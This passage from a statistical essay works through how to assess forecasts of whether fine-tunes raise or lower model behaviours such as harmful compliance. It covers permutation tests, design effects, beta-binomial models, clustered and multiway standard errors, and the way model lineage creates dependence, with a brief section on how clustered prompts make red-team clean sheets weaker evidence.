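For a single cluster, the shuffle test is the one-sided version of Fisher's exact test. Let n be the number of fine-tunes, u the number that went up and m the number of "up" calls. The chance that exactly x of the "up" calls are right is

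P(x) = C(u, x) · C(n − u, m − x) / C(n, m)

The total number of hits is n − u − m + 2x, where x is the number of correct "up" calls. Shuffling leaves n, u and m unchanged, so counting all the hits is equivalent to counting the correct "up" calls, as Fisher's test does. Sitthiyot and Holasut list Fisher's test among the standard tests of directional forecasts, alongside the Pesaran–Timmermann test, which is common for economic series.

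Henriksson and Merton (1981), in *On Market Timing and Investment Performance Part II*, arrived at the same formula for investors who predict whether shares will beat safe securities. They add the chance of a correct forecast when shares win to the chance of a correct forecast when shares lose. The sum is 1 for a forecaster without skill. Someone who always predicts that shares will win scores 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so they will never pass Henriksson and Merton's test, though they can pass a test based on coin flips if shares usually win.

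### When shuffling is fair

Fisher's best-known example was a woman who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. As Hemerik and Goeman (2019) explain in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, she received eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and had to pick out the four with milk first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, and because the experimenter randomised the order, a guesser has a 1/70 chance of getting them all right even if she favours certain positions.

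Nobody randomises which datasets make a model sycophantic, so the shuffle test has to assume that either the calls or the outcomes are exchangeable within the cluster. The calls are exchangeable if a forecaster without insight would have been equally likely to make them in any order, and the outcomes are exchangeable if they were equally likely to occur in any order. Strongly correlated outcomes can still be exchangeable, provided that no two fine-tunes in the cluster are more alike than any other two.

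Repeated runs do invalidate the permutation test. Suppose the twelve fine-tunes are six datasets with two random seeds each. A forecaster would naturally make the same call for both seeds, and both runs would usually move the same way. Most of the 924 arrangements give different calls to two seeds of the same dataset, which a guesser would not do. The solution is to shuffle the calls by dataset, keeping each pair together. With three datasets called "up" and three "down", there are 20 arrangements, and a perfect record has a p-value of 0.05 instead of 0.0011.

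*Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) develops general rules of this kind for brain-imaging studies that include twins and other siblings. The method keeps families together, but it can swap whole families of the same size and structure and, under some designs, members within a family. An earlier paper, *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, describes both shuffling within blocks and shuffling whole blocks. These restrictions reduce the number of possible arrangements, which may make a test less able to detect real skill.

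Exchangeability also fails when a cluster mixes fine-tunes with different base rates. *Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) describes a hypothetical planet with two islands, one warm and one cold, where forecasters draw temperatures at random from their own island's climate. These forecasts have no skill on either island. But when Hamill and Juras pooled the two sets and scored them on whether the temperature would exceed zero, three standard measures showed skill, and the scores rose as the difference between the climates grew.

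In Cao and colleagues' study, 81 of the 90 fine-tunes on general instruction datasets raised harmful compliance by at least ten points, compared with 3 of the 48 on mathematics or medical exam questions. If anything below that threshold counts as "down", a forecaster could call "up" for six fine-tunes of the first kind and "down" for six of the second. All twelve calls would have a 36% chance of being correct if the outcomes are independent, and shuffling all twelve together would give that perfect record a p-value of 0.0011. But the forecaster only needs to know one fact about the two kinds of data. To test for knowledge beyond that fact, the researcher has to shuffle the calls separately within each kind, which gives a p-value of 1 because the calls within each kind are identical.

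### Foreseeing the common direction

The shuffle test measures discrimination, the ability to tell which interventions in a cluster will raise a behaviour and which will lower it. It does not measure whether the forecaster foresaw the direction they had in common. A p-value of 1 can therefore be unfair to a forecaster who correctly expected all twelve fine-tunes to weaken refusal. The forecast could have come from a sound theory, and changing a few calls to "down" just to pass the test would have made it worse.

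Twelve correct "up" calls on closely related fine-tunes deserve credit as roughly one success. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar bet. In 2023, a forecaster who thinks the presidential election is a toss-up has to answer many questions about US politics in 2025. The forecaster picks a winner and answers every question as if that candidate will win. Half the time the results will be excellent, and the number of correct answers will depend mainly on how many questions there were. The twelve calls count for somewhat more than one success if the fine-tunes can move in different directions, and for less if "up" was the usual answer anyway.

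Henriksson and Merton make the same distinction in investment research, between "macro" forecasts about the whole market and "micro" forecasts about how single shares will do relative to the market. Skill at macro forecasting can be tested only over many periods, which correspond here to many clusters. If a forecaster names the common direction for twelve unrelated base models, six up and six down, and is right each time, shuffling the calls between the clusters gives a p-value of 1/924.

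Discrimination can be tested only where the outcomes differ. If all twelve fine-tunes go up, reordering a forecaster's calls never changes the number of hits, so even a forecaster who understood each dataset perfectly would get a p-value of 1. All 90 of Cao and colleagues' instruction fine-tunes raised harmful compliance, so forecasts of the sign cannot be used to test who can tell them apart. With the ten-point threshold, there are nine exceptions to identify. A forecaster who expects a uniform rise could instead predict which six of the twelve fine-tunes will rise most, and a perfect answer would again have a probability of 1/924 by chance. Directions vary more in steering experiments. Ong and colleagues found that the size of a side effect depends largely on the behaviour being measured, but that its direction depends on the combination of the measured and steered behaviours.

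## How much evidence is left in twelve correct calls on related fine-tunes?

If a forecaster calls "up" for twelve fine-tunes of one base model, the hits are as strongly correlated as the outcomes. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, ρ, the correlation between two results from the same cluster. Here the cluster is the twelve fine-tunes, and each result is a hit or a miss.

There is an equivalent definition in terms of variance. Imagine many clusters of fine-tunes, each with its own hit rate θ, and let s be the average of θ over all of them. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines ρ as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, which for hits and misses is

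ρ = Var(θ) / (s(1 − s))

ρ is 0 when the hit rate is the same in every cluster, and 1 when the forecaster gets every call right in half the clusters and every call wrong in the other half. Hit rates of 75% in half the clusters and 25% in the rest give a ρ of 0.25.

### The design effect

The survey statistician Leslie Kish popularised a correction for samples that come in clusters, such as several people from one household. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, derive it for a language model's repeated attempts at one problem, and the same steps work for direction calls. Score each of m calls in a cluster as 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Each score has variance s(1 − s), and any two have covariance ρs(1 − s). The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances, and there are m of the former and m(m − 1) of the latter, so

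Var(hits) = m · s(1 − s) + m(m − 1) · ρ · s(1 − s) = m · s(1 − s) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. It is 1 when the calls are independent and m when they all succeed or fail together.

Someone guessing at random on twelve calls gets six hits on average. If the calls are independent, the variance is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.7 hits, so a perfect record is 3.5 standard deviations above average. If the calls have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.3, the variance is 12.9 and the standard deviation is 3.6 hits, so a perfect record is only 1.7 standard deviations above average.

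Dividing the number of calls by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent calls that would estimate the hit rate equally precisely. For n calls in clusters of m, it is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). With a single cluster, n and m are the same:

| ρ | Design effect, 12 calls | Effective sample size, 12 calls | Effective sample size, 24 calls | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
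| 0 | 1 | 12 | 24 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column shows the limit as the cluster grows. At ρ = 0.3, the second call adds about half an independent call and the twelfth adds 0.04. Adding more fine-tunes from the same cluster cannot raise the total above 3.3. Twelve calls spread evenly over six unrelated base models would count as 9.2 independent calls at the same ρ.

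*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) turns the formula round to find how many correlated observations are worth n₀ independent ones:

n = n₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ)

At ρ = 0.3, it takes 21 related calls to match the evidence from three independent ones, and no number of related calls can match four. Even at ρ = 0.1, the ceiling is ten independent calls, so no number of related calls can match twelve.

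Bay and Yearick point out that the formula still holds when some pairs of calls are more correlated than others, provided that ρ is the average correlation over all pairs and each call has the same chance of being right. Suppose the twelve fine-tunes come from six datasets, with two random seeds each. If calls on two seeds of the same dataset have a correlation of 0.8 and all other pairs have a correlation of 0.2, the average over the 66 pairs is 0.25 and the effective sample size is 3.2.

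When clusters differ in size, the calculation should use the sum of the squared sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) shows that the average size, which is commonly used, understates the variance when ρ is positive, because large clusters contain more pairs. For clusters of eight, two and two fine-tunes, the correct value is 6, while the average is 4. At ρ = 0.3, the twelve calls are then equivalent to 4.8 independent ones, instead of the 6.3 that the average gives.

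### The chance of a perfect record

The effective sample size depends only on the variance of the hit rate, but the chance of a perfect record depends on much more. If a cluster has hit rate θ and the calls are otherwise independent, all twelve are right with probability θ¹². The overall chance is the average of θ¹² over clusters, which depends heavily on how often θ is close to 1. Two distributions of θ can have the same variance and very different averages of θ¹², so twelve hits with an effective sample size of 2.8 are not necessarily as impressive as 2.8 heads in a row.

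We can see this by calculating the chance in three ways for a forecaster without insight, whose average hit rate is 1/2.

**Shared cause.** With probability λ, a single coin flip decides whether all twelve calls are right or all are wrong. Otherwise, each call gets its own coin flip. This would describe fine-tunes that sometimes all lose the habit of refusing and otherwise go their own ways. A perfect record has probability

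P = λ/2 + (1 − λ)/4096

Two calls are both right with probability λ/2 + (1 − λ)/4, which is λ/4 more than the 1/4 expected from independent calls. This difference is the covariance, and dividing it by the variance of a single call, 1/4, gives ρ = λ.

**Beta-binomial.** Each cluster draws its hit rate from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0.1, the hit rates form a hump around 1/2 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so rates close to 1 are rare. Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori (2008), in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, give the chance that the next call is a hit after k hits in a row. For an average hit rate of 1/2, it is

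[(1 − ρ)/2 + kρ] / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Multiplying the values for k = 0 to 11 gives the chance of twelve hits.

**Shortcut.** This raises 1/2 to the power of the effective sample size, as if the record consisted of 5.7 or 2.8 coin flips.

| ρ | Shared cause | Beta-binomial | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00024 | 0.00024 | 0.00024 |
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.0074 | 0.019 |
| 0.3 | 0.150 | 0.063 | 0.145 |
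| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.161 | 0.278 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Even a ρ of 0.1 makes a perfect record at least thirty times as likely as under independence. The size of the increase depends on the model, and at ρ = 0.1 the shared-cause probability is almost seven times the beta-binomial one. The shortcut gives a value between the two at ρ = 0.1 and 0.3 but exceeds both at 0.5, so it is not a safe upper or lower bound.

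The two models differ in how likely they make another hit after a run of hits. At ρ = 0.1, they agree exactly on the first three calls, giving a 50% chance of a hit at the start, 55% after one hit and 59% after two. They first differ on the fourth call, where the shared-cause model gives 65% and the beta-binomial gives 63%. By the twelfth call, they give 99.6% and 77.5%. Eleven hits in a row are very unlikely from separate coin flips, so in the shared-cause model they almost prove that one coin decided every call, which makes the twelfth hit nearly certain. In the beta-binomial model, they only suggest that this cluster has a high hit rate, and each further call can still be wrong.

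The order is reversed for nearly perfect records, with the beta-binomial model giving the higher chance of ten or more hits. At ρ = 0.1 that chance is 0.087 in the beta-binomial model and 0.067 with a shared cause. At ρ = 0.3 the figures are 0.21 and 0.16. The shared cause adds probability only to twelve hits and to none, while the beta-binomial model also makes ten and eleven hits more likely.

Other distributions give an even wider range. Suppose θ is 1 in one cluster out of eleven and 0.45 in the rest. The average is 1/2, ρ is 0.1 and the chance of twelve hits is 0.091. If θ is instead 0 in one cluster out of eleven and 0.55 in the rest, the average and ρ are the same but the chance is 0.0007. These are the largest and smallest values possible at ρ = 0.1 when each cluster has its own hit rate, and they differ by a factor of 130.

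When most fine-tunes move a behaviour in the same direction, correlation also makes it more likely that someone who always guesses that direction will get every call right. If 70% of fine-tunes raise the behaviour, someone who always says "up" gets twelve independent calls right with probability 0.014. At ρ = 0.3, that probability rises to 0.22 with a shared cause and 0.21 in the beta-binomial model. The shortcut gives 0.37.

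### Comparing the models with real results

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, provides real results to compare with these calculations, though they come from language models used as judges rather than from fine-tunes. Nine models from seven families answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli marked each answer against the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones.

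Each question is a cluster of nine results. The judges were wrong 32.5% of the time on average, and this rate and the correlation are all that the formulas need:

| | All nine right | All nine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 29.0% | 5.1% |
| Independent | 2.9% | 0.004% |
| Shared cause | 28% | 13% |
| Beta-binomial | 29% | 4.7% |
| Shortcut | 42% | 8.6% |

The beta-binomial model comes close on both unanimous successes and unanimous failures. The shared-cause model is about right on the successes but predicts far too many failures, and the shortcut is well off on both. This makes sense if questions range gradually from easy to hard. Fine-tunes may behave differently, because a strong common cause, such as a general loss of refusal, could act more like a single coin flip that decides all the outcomes together.

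Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, also found that the beta-binomial model worked much better than one that assumes independence. They had seven models judge whether answers matched a reference, ten times per answer. On the balanced part of their test, where half the answers were correct, the correlation ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. They also estimated how often each judge accepted a wrong answer. When they treated the ratings as independent given the true label, the 95% intervals missed the value based on human labels in all 42 settings. The beta-binomial model raised coverage to 90% on the balanced part of the test.

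Research on human forecasters has the same problem, but there it makes good forecasters look bad. In Cooke's Classical Model, a method for weighting experts, each expert gives ranges for questions with known answers and is scored by a p-value for the hypothesis that the ranges are well calibrated. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that if the questions share a cause, one surprise can push many answers out of range. In simulations, a test meant to reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three social science studies, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Calleo also found that dividing by a single design effect was not enough, because dependence affects some patterns of error more than others.

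### The same correction in red-team tests

Red-teaming means attacking a model with prompts designed to produce harmful output. Many prompts in a test are variations on a few templates, so a model that refuses one is likely to refuse others from the same template. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies Kish's correction to these families of prompts. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for families of ten and 3.4 for families of 25. For families of 25, the effective sample size is therefore 29% of the number of prompts.

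Kaur calls putting the effective sample size into a binomial formula "a first-order heuristic rather than an identity" and recommends a beta-binomial model instead. She illustrates the difference with a "clean sheet", a test with no harmful outputs. AdvBench, a widely used test, has 520 prompts. If a model responds harmfully to one prompt in a thousand and the prompts are independent, it has a 59% chance of a clean sheet. If the prompts instead form 20 families of 26, with ρ = 0.1 within each family, the chance is 86% by the binomial shortcut and 78% by the beta-binomial model. A clean sheet is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be if the prompts were independent, but the shortcut overstates how much weaker.

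Kaur's reporting template includes ρ and the effective sample size, but not an exact binomial confidence interval based on that sample size, because such an interval requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends calculating the exact interval from the original counts and reporting a separate interval that models the clustering.

For the Claude 2 model card, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and reported that four prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. In one of the four cases, about half of the responses were affected. Without the number of harmful responses or a value of ρ, readers cannot work out the rate per response or how precise it is. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about leading models and found that none reported how the results depended on one another.

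### Where a value of ρ could come from

A forecaster cannot estimate ρ from a perfect record, because the standard estimate compares the variation between clusters with the variation within them, and twelve hits in one cluster have neither. The forecaster has to take ρ from other fine-tunes or show how the conclusion changes with it. The chance of guessing all twelve correctly exceeds 5% once ρ reaches 0.10 in the shared-cause model or about 0.27 in the beta-binomial model.

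One source of correlation is the single base-model score with which researchers compare all twelve fine-tunes. Suppose none of the fine-tunes has a real effect and the thirteen scores differ only by independent, identically distributed noise. All twelve changes are then positive whenever the base model's score is the lowest of the thirteen. Someone who predicts "up" every time therefore has a 1 in 13 chance (0.077) of a perfect record, compared with 1 in 4096 if the changes were independent. Ignoring small changes or measuring the base model more precisely would reduce this risk.

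In this example, the changes have the correlation of 0.5 derived earlier, but their directions have a correlation of only 1/3. The beta-binomial model with ρ = 1/3 gives a probability of exactly 1/13, while the shared-cause model and the shortcut both give about 0.17. Noonan notes that the correlation between which side of a threshold scores fall on can be lower or higher than the correlation between the scores themselves, and can change with the threshold. In one collection of documents, 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent rows for estimating the median of a score and 621 for estimating its 95th percentile. A value of ρ estimated for "any rise" may therefore be wrong for "a rise of at least ten points".

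The value of ρ also depends on what is being estimated. Bay and Yearick analysed records in which language models attempted each mathematics problem 10,000 times. For estimating accuracy on the whole benchmark, ρ was between 0.41 and 0.61, so all the attempts at one problem gave about as much information as two independent attempts. But for estimating the success rate on a single problem, the attempts were independent. Likewise, twelve fine-tunes of one Llama model may provide a good deal of evidence about a forecaster's accuracy on that model but very little about accuracy on base models in general.

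Shared ancestry probably raises ρ. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic product labelling, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 small models the same kind of safety training and measured how often each failed to refuse harmful requests. The pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in this rate, the particular base model for 32% and the seed used in later training for 19%. These results describe levels rather than changes, so they do not give a ρ for direction calls, but they suggest that models with the same base can have much in common.

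Few published figures concern the effects of fine-tuning itself. The closest come from Chen and colleagues, who recorded whether each fine-tune raised each of 16 kinds of bad behaviour by enough to count. They attribute 8% of the variance to the behaviour, 33% to the dataset and 19% to the model. The remaining 40% comes from particular combinations of model and dataset, and from noise. Chen and colleagues describe the first three shares as ceilings, because they calculated the group averages from the same results the averages were meant to explain. If we treat these shares as sources of correlation, two fine-tunes of one model on different datasets have a correlation of up to 0.27 for the same behaviour (8% plus 19%), and two models fine-tuned on the same dataset have a correlation of up to 0.41 (8% plus 33%).

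At a ρ of 0.27, twelve identical calls provide as much evidence as 3.0 independent ones, and at 0.41, as much as 2.2. If each call has an even chance of being right, a guesser gets all twelve right with probability 0.05 at the lower ρ and 0.11 at the higher under the beta-binomial model. Under a shared-cause model, the probabilities are 0.14 and 0.21.

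## How should hits be grouped, and what does grouping do to the error bars?

The effective sample size depends on ρ, which a forecaster with a single cluster has to guess or take from another source. If the record covers several base models and includes some misses, the forecaster can instead calculate a clustered standard error, which doesn't require a separate estimate of ρ. It reflects how the misses are grouped, and misses that occur together are a sign of correlated calls.

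### The clustered standard error

Miller gives the formula for test questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. For direction calls, let s_ic be 1 if call i in cluster c is a hit and 0 if it is a miss, let s̄ be the overall hit rate and let n be the number of calls. Then

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) · Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n). The triple sum covers every pair of different calls within each cluster, counting each pair in both orders. The product for a pair is positive if both calls are hits or both are misses, and negative if they differ. When hits in a cluster are unrelated, the products tend to cancel and the two standard errors are similar. The sum omits pairs from different clusters because the formula assumes that clusters are independent.

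Suppose a forecaster makes three calls on each of four base models and gets 3, 3, 3 and 0 right. The hit rate is 75%, with an ordinary standard error of 12.5 percentage points. Each hit is 0.25 above the average and each miss is 0.75 below it. To account for grouping, multiply these deviations for every pair of calls on the same base model, counting each pair in both orders. The three successful base models give 18 products of 0.0625 and the failed one gives six of 0.5625, for a total of 4.5. Dividing by 12² gives 0.03125, and adding the ordinary variance of 0.015625 gives 0.046875. The grouped standard error is the square root of this, or 21.7 points. The variance is three times the ordinary one, so the effective sample size is four rather than twelve, or one for each base model.

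If the three misses had fallen on three different base models, the clustered error would have been only 7.2 points, well below the ordinary error. That would be poor evidence of precision, because three misses placed at random land on three different base models in 108 of 220 arrangements, about half the time. They all land on the same one in only 4 of 220, so the original record is fair evidence that the calls are correlated. Clustered errors estimated from so few clusters are unreliable and tend to be too small.

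Miller also calculated both errors for Anthropic models on three real tests:

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | About 1,000 |
| MGSM (mathematics problems in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | About 700 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | About 2,900 |

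The last column divides the number of questions by the squared ratio of the two errors.

### The cluster bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data with replacement and measuring how much the result varies. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library for comparing language models. The library includes a cluster bootstrap, which draws whole clusters instead of single observations. For the record above, each new sample consists of four draws from the four base models, and each draw includes all three of that model's calls.

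The failed base model is absent from 32% of these samples, which have a hit rate of 100%. It appears once in 42% of samples, giving 75%, and twice in 21%, giving 50%. The remaining 5% have a hit rate of 25% or 0%. The standard deviation is 21.7 points, matching the formula, and the middle 95% of samples run from 25% to 100%. If we resample the twelve calls individually, the standard deviation falls to 12.5 points and the range narrows to 50% to 100%.

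Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. The formula is enough for a plain hit rate, but the margin over the constant-direction baseline is more complicated because the more common direction can change from one sample to the next. A bootstrap accounts for this by recalculating the baseline in each resample.

Some calls compare two fine-tunes, so they have no single cluster to belong to. A forecaster who ranks twelve fine-tunes by how much a behaviour will rise is implicitly making 66 pairwise calls, and each fine-tune is involved in eleven of them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had the same problem with 703 pairs formed from 38 models. They resampled the models and rebuilt the pairs from each sample. If σ_g² is the variance that each model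 contributes to its pairs and σ_e² is the variance specific to a pair, the average over all pairs of M models has variance

4σ_g²/M + σ_e²/(M(M − 1)/2)

The first term shrinks only as the number of models grows, however many pairs they form. Tieman and Markou attribute 58.6% of the variance in their main measure of diversity to individual models. At that share, the average over the 703 pairs is about as precise as an average over 32 independent pairs.

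### When there are no misses

If all twelve calls are hits, none differs from the average, so the ordinary and clustered standard errors are both zero. The cluster bootstrap fails too, because every sample it draws contains only hits. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that an interval of zero width wrongly suggests certainty.

Even a record with one miss cannot show that failures are shared within a base model, because there is no second miss to fall alongside the first. For eleven hits out of twelve forecasts on four base models, the clustered standard error is 7.2 points and the ordinary one is 8.0, wherever the miss falls and however correlated the forecasts really are.

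Bowyer and colleagues tested several kinds of interval on simulated evaluations with known true accuracies. With 100 independent questions, 95% intervals from the usual normal approximation contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. When the questions came in clusters, the ordinary standard error, the clustered standard error and the bootstrap all gave unreliable intervals in small samples. Only a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model, which puts a prior distribution on both the overall success rate and the spread between clusters, had the right coverage at every sample size. Miller's results come from tests with hundreds of clusters, so these findings don't contradict them, but they do rule out his formula for most records of direction calls.

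The Bayesian approach still gives an interval for a perfect record. If every long-run hit rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand and we fix ρ in advance, twelve hits out of twelve give these results:

| How the twelve calls are related | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| All independent | 75% |
| Four base models, three calls each, ρ = 1 | 48% |
| One base model, ρ = 0.3 | 44% |
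| One base model, ρ = 1 | 16% |

The values of ρ in this table are assumptions, because ρ cannot be estimated from a perfect record. The 0.3 in the third row is close to the upper bound of 0.27 derived from Chen and colleagues' results. A test of whether the forecaster was guessing also needs a value of ρ, but the variance of a single call does not have to be estimated from the record, because it follows from the null hypothesis that the hit rate is 1/2.

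### Calls that share several things at once

Two calls can share a base model, a dataset family, a behaviour and a judge, and grouping by one of these ignores the others. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller extended the clustered standard error to such cases in *Robust Inference with Multiway Clustering* (2011). *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) illustrates the problem with people grouped both by the sector they work in and by the area they live in. With calls grouped by base model and by dataset, the variance is

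V = V_base + V_dataset − V_both

V_base and V_dataset are the squared clustered errors when calls are grouped only by base model or only by dataset. V_both is the squared error when calls are grouped together only if they share both. The formula includes every pair of calls that share a base model or a dataset, and subtracting V_both avoids double-counting pairs that share both. For three groupings, we add the three single-grouping terms, subtract the three terms for overlaps between two groupings, and add back the term for the overlap of all three. Four groupings require fifteen terms.

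Suppose the record of 3, 3, 3 and 0 came from training each of the four base models on the same three datasets. Every dataset then has three hits and one miss, which matches the overall average, so V_dataset is zero. Each combination of base model and dataset occurs once, so V_both is the ordinary variance. The two-way variance is 0.046875 + 0 − 0.015625 = 0.03125, which gives a standard error of 17.7 points. This is smaller than the 21.7 points from grouping by base model alone, even though it allows for a second source of dependence, because the misses happened to be spread evenly over the datasets. Leaving out the subtraction gives 21.7 points again, and a standard error calculated that way can never be smaller than either one-way error.

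Econometricians disagree about how much this weakness matters. *Asymptotic Theory for Two-Way Clustering* (2023) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the two-way estimate approaches the true variance in large samples, even if one of the groupings was unnecessary. *Clustering with Potential Multidimensionality* (2024) finds that the estimate can be too small when the target is a finite population, and proposes a more cautious one. *Design-Based Multi-Way Clustering* (2023) also finds that it can be too small, but its simulations suggest that the standard estimate usually works well and that a conservative alternative is often too large. These results are not much help with only four base models and three datasets, so it is safer to report the largest of the standard errors.

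No grouping can correct for a cause that all the calls share. If one judge scores all twelve, grouping by judge puts them in a single cluster. Differences from the average add up to zero over the whole record, so V_judge is zero. V_both then equals V_base, and the two-way formula gives a variance of zero. Researchers can deal with this only by using more judges or by limiting the claim to what that judge would score.

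### Grouping by design

Abadie and colleagues propose in the 2017 version of their paper that the study's design should determine whether to cluster. They note that the usual argument, based on correlation, would justify clustering a study of wages and education by age group just as well as by state. Clustering by base model is necessary if the researcher first sampled some base models from a larger population and then sampled fine-tunes of each, or if the treatment was assigned to whole base models together. If neither is true, they advise against clustering, even when it would change the standard errors.

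They show what happens when this rule is ignored, using the simulated population in which a treatment helps half the clusters and harms the other half. It had ten million members in 100 clusters. They repeatedly sampled 1% of the members at random, so the samples covered all 100 clusters, and each member's treatment was also assigned at random. The ordinary standard error was 0.007, and its 95% intervals contained the true average effect 95% of the time. The clustered standard error was 0.051, about seven times as large, and its intervals contained the true effect every time.

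The clustered error was too large because it allows for clusters in the population that are missing from the sample, and this sample included every cluster. If the 100 clusters had been drawn at random from 1,000, the clustered error would have been correct. The data could look identical in both cases, so a researcher has to use the study design to decide whether to cluster. This conflicts with the advice Cameron and Miller describe as the consensus, which is to prefer larger clusters as long as enough of them remain.

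A forecaster with twelve hits on fine-tunes of one Llama model might therefore object that counting them as two or three is an over-correction. For a claim about that Llama model alone, the objection is right. The population contains only one base model, and the record includes it. If the datasets were sampled independently, the twelve calls count as twelve, and the interval that starts at 75% applies. If several datasets are variants of one another, they should be grouped by family. A broader claim needs different groups:

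| What the hit rate is meant to describe | How to group the calls |
|---|---|
| This base model, with new datasets | By dataset family |
| These four base models, with new datasets | By dataset family |
| New base models, with the same datasets | By base model |
| New base models and new datasets | By both |

If the researcher measured the Llama model's own score only once, all the calls share the error in that measurement, and narrowing the claim does not remove it. A precise hit rate also does not prove insight if the forecaster said "up" for all twelve fine-tunes. In Abadie and colleagues' terms, that shared "up" is a treatment assigned to the whole cluster, so a test of insight has to treat the twelve calls as one group even when an estimate of the hit rate does not.

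### Models that descend from other models

Clusters treat two models as either related or unrelated, but fine-tunes often form lineages. A developer may train a chat model from a base model, a medical model from the chat model, and a more cautious medical model from that one. Each model inherits the changes made to its ancestors.

Suppose the first fine-tune changes a behaviour score by a, and the second, trained from the first, changes it by a further b. The total changes from the original model are then a and a + b. If a and b are independent and come from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the two totals have a correlation of 0.71 and the same sign 75% of the time. In a chain of twelve such fine-tunes, the chance that all twelve score above the original model is C(24, 12)/4¹², or 0.16. If the researcher instead compares each model with its parent, the chance that all twelve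 comparisons show an increase is 1/4096.

The biologist Joseph Felsenstein argued in 1985 that related species are not independent evidence. They inherit traits from common ancestors, so a trait that evolved once can appear in dozens of species, and counting each species separately exaggerates the support for a theory. He proposed comparing relatives with one another, because the differences between them arose after their lineages split. Comparing a fine-tune with its parent similarly removes the changes the fine-tune inherited, but models in a lineage can also inherit a tendency to change in the same way. If every model in the lineage easily stops refusing requests, for example, the changes from parent to child can still all go in the same direction.

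Linguists have the same problem with languages. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, examined a reported link between a language's number of speakers and its number of distinct sounds. Across 1,182 languages treated as independent, the correlation was 0.39. When he separated differences between language families from differences within them, the correlation was 0.58 between families and −0.07 within them, so the overall link came from differences between families. The tendency of languages that rely on suffixes to place words like "in" after the noun held up better. It remained strong between families, although he could not tell from the data whether it also held within them.

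Jäger also explains why grouping by family is too crude. It treats Spanish as being as closely related to Greek as to Portuguese, and young families as being as tightly knit as ancient ones. His alternative uses a family tree, on which the correlation between two languages' traits falls with the length t of the path that connects them:

correlation = e^(−λt)

The parameter λ sets how quickly the resemblance fades. For example, twelve fine-tunes might come from three intermediate models, four from each, with all three descended from one base model. Two fine-tunes with the same parent are two steps apart, and two that share only a grandparent are four steps apart. If the correlation between hits is 0.8 at two steps, it is 0.64 at four. The average correlation over all 66 pairs is then 0.68, which makes the twelve calls equivalent to 1.4 independent ones.

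Developers do not always disclose what their models descend from. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a method from genetics to infer it from a model's outputs. They treat a prompt as a gene and the first four characters of the model's continuation as the variant of that gene. They settled on 128 prompts with 32 continuations each. If P₁(a|g) is how often the first model gives continuation a to prompt g, and P₂(a|g) is the same for the second, the similarity of the two models is

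S = Σ P₁(a|g)P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² · Σ P₂(a|g)²)

with each sum running over all prompts and continuations. The distance between the models is −log S, and a standard algorithm turns the distances into a tree.

Yax and colleagues checked the method on five models from the Mistral family whose ancestry was public, and it recovered the correct tree from mathematical prompts. Prompts taken from code gave the right branches but put the root in the wrong place. When they applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models, the models mostly grouped by family, but the groups did not always reflect descent. OPT, Pythia and one Falcon model appeared close together, probably because their developers had trained them on versions of the same web data. The algorithm also places every model at the tip of a branch, even when it is the ancestor of others in the sample, as Mistral 7B was. Chat services add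 their own text to each prompt, so two models may not be continuing the same text.

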